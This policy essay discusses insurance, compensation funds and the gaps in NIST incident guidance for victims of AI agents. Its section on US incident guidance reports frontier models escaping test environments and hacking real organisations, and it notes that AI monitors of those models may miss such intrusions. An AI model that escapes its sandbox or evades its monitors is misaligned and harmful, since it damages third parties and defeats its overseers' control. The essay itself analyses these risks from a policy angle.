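Some ordinary policies are covering less. In January 2026, Verisk, which drafts standard wording for many US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. These policies normally cover bodily injury, property damage and certain other wrongs, including defamation. The false fraud report might qualify as defamation, so a manufacturer whose policy has the broadest of these exclusions could lose the cover it was counting on. Insurers choose whether to add the exclusions, so companies with apparently similar policies may have quite different protection. The manufacturer needs to read its renewal documents before recording the risk as transferred in its risk register.

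Insurers have good reason to worry about AI agents that share a model, because those agents may fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each using an agent with a 1% chance a year of causing a $200,000 claim. The insurer should expect ten claims a year, totalling $2 million. If the failures are independent, the chance of more than 20 claims in a year is below 0.2%, so reserves of $4 million are nearly always enough. If all the agents use the same model and either all fail or none do, the expected cost is still $2 million a year, but there is a 1% chance each year of $200 million in claims.

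Real agents fall somewhere in between, probably close enough to the bad case to concern an insurer. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Insuring companies that use different models therefore spreads the risk less than it appears to. An insurer can respond with lower coverage limits, higher premiums or a cap on how many customers may share one model, but each leaves more of the risk uninsured.

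Liability insurance normally pays only when the insured company is legally liable. It doesn't help the customer who paid $6 too much or the company that can't trace the agent that attacked it. Even a generous policy pays only money, which can't make leaked medical records private again. The supplier might get its $200,000 back and still be distrusted by its bank or lose two customers. For harms like these, spending on preventing the error makes more sense than insuring against it.

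In the United Kingdom, the Motor Insurers' Bureau compensates people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers, and insurers fund it through a levy. A similar fund for AI agents could pay victims who can't identify the agent that harmed them in the open environment, which nobody governs as a whole. It would need a way to verify that an agent caused the harm, which is much harder than establishing that a car hit someone. Careful companies would also pay for the failures of careless ones. As a last resort, the fund still looks fairer than leaving the victim with the whole loss.

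### Victims in the US incident guidance

Agents have recently harmed organisations that weren't using them. Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and others disclosed that models had escaped from test environments over the summer of 2026 and hacked real organisations and websites. Many of the companies' researchers thought there might have been hundreds or even thousands of such escapes.

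The US government released its ten practices for AI incidents in October in response to these events. In a 3 December opinion piece, *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Parnes (2026) argues that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed.

The criticism is wrong if it means that the guidance leaves out victims. NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) devotes its eighth practice to coordinating with affected parties. Another item calls for channels through which affected third parties can report incidents and provide information. Effects on external systems count towards an incident's severity. The guidance also allows an organisation to use AI systems to attack its own controls only where a stray action couldn't harm critical systems.

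The criticism is stronger if it concerns whose problem the document is meant to solve. A footnote distinguishes a "control incident", in which an AI system is the source, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. The ten practices are mostly for organisations at the source, chiefly developers and testers, and a company that an agent has just broken into needs a different document. The NSA (2026) encourages a much wider group to adopt the practices, namely all organisations that use AI systems, but it emphasises the benefit to those organisations' own resilience.

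Voluntary practices also don't give an injured company any rights. None of the ten headings mentions compensation, so the list doesn't establish who pays for the harm. A developer could follow every practice, inform the company it harmed, publish a frank account and still decline to pay for the repairs. Incident guidance isn't the place to write liability law, and the agencies behind it can't create a right to damages by publishing it.

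Victims also depend on the source to notice an intrusion. Johnson reports that Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress in October that developers rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor their models during tests. If the monitor misses an intrusion and the victim doesn't detect it either, nobody will report it or make a claim. The guidance warns against relying only on AI systems for monitoring and recommends independent auditors. Those measures could help victims considerably, even though the guidance lists them under preparation and detection.

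Fairly modest additions would answer much of the criticism. A developer could be required to notify an affected organisation within a fixed number of days, name a contact and hand over the agent's logs concerning the victim's systems. With those logs, the victim could repair the damage sooner and prove whose agent caused it. Advice for affected organisations would fit naturally in NIST's general guide to cybersecurity incidents, SP 800-61. In November, NIST listed an update of that guide among its areas for future work.
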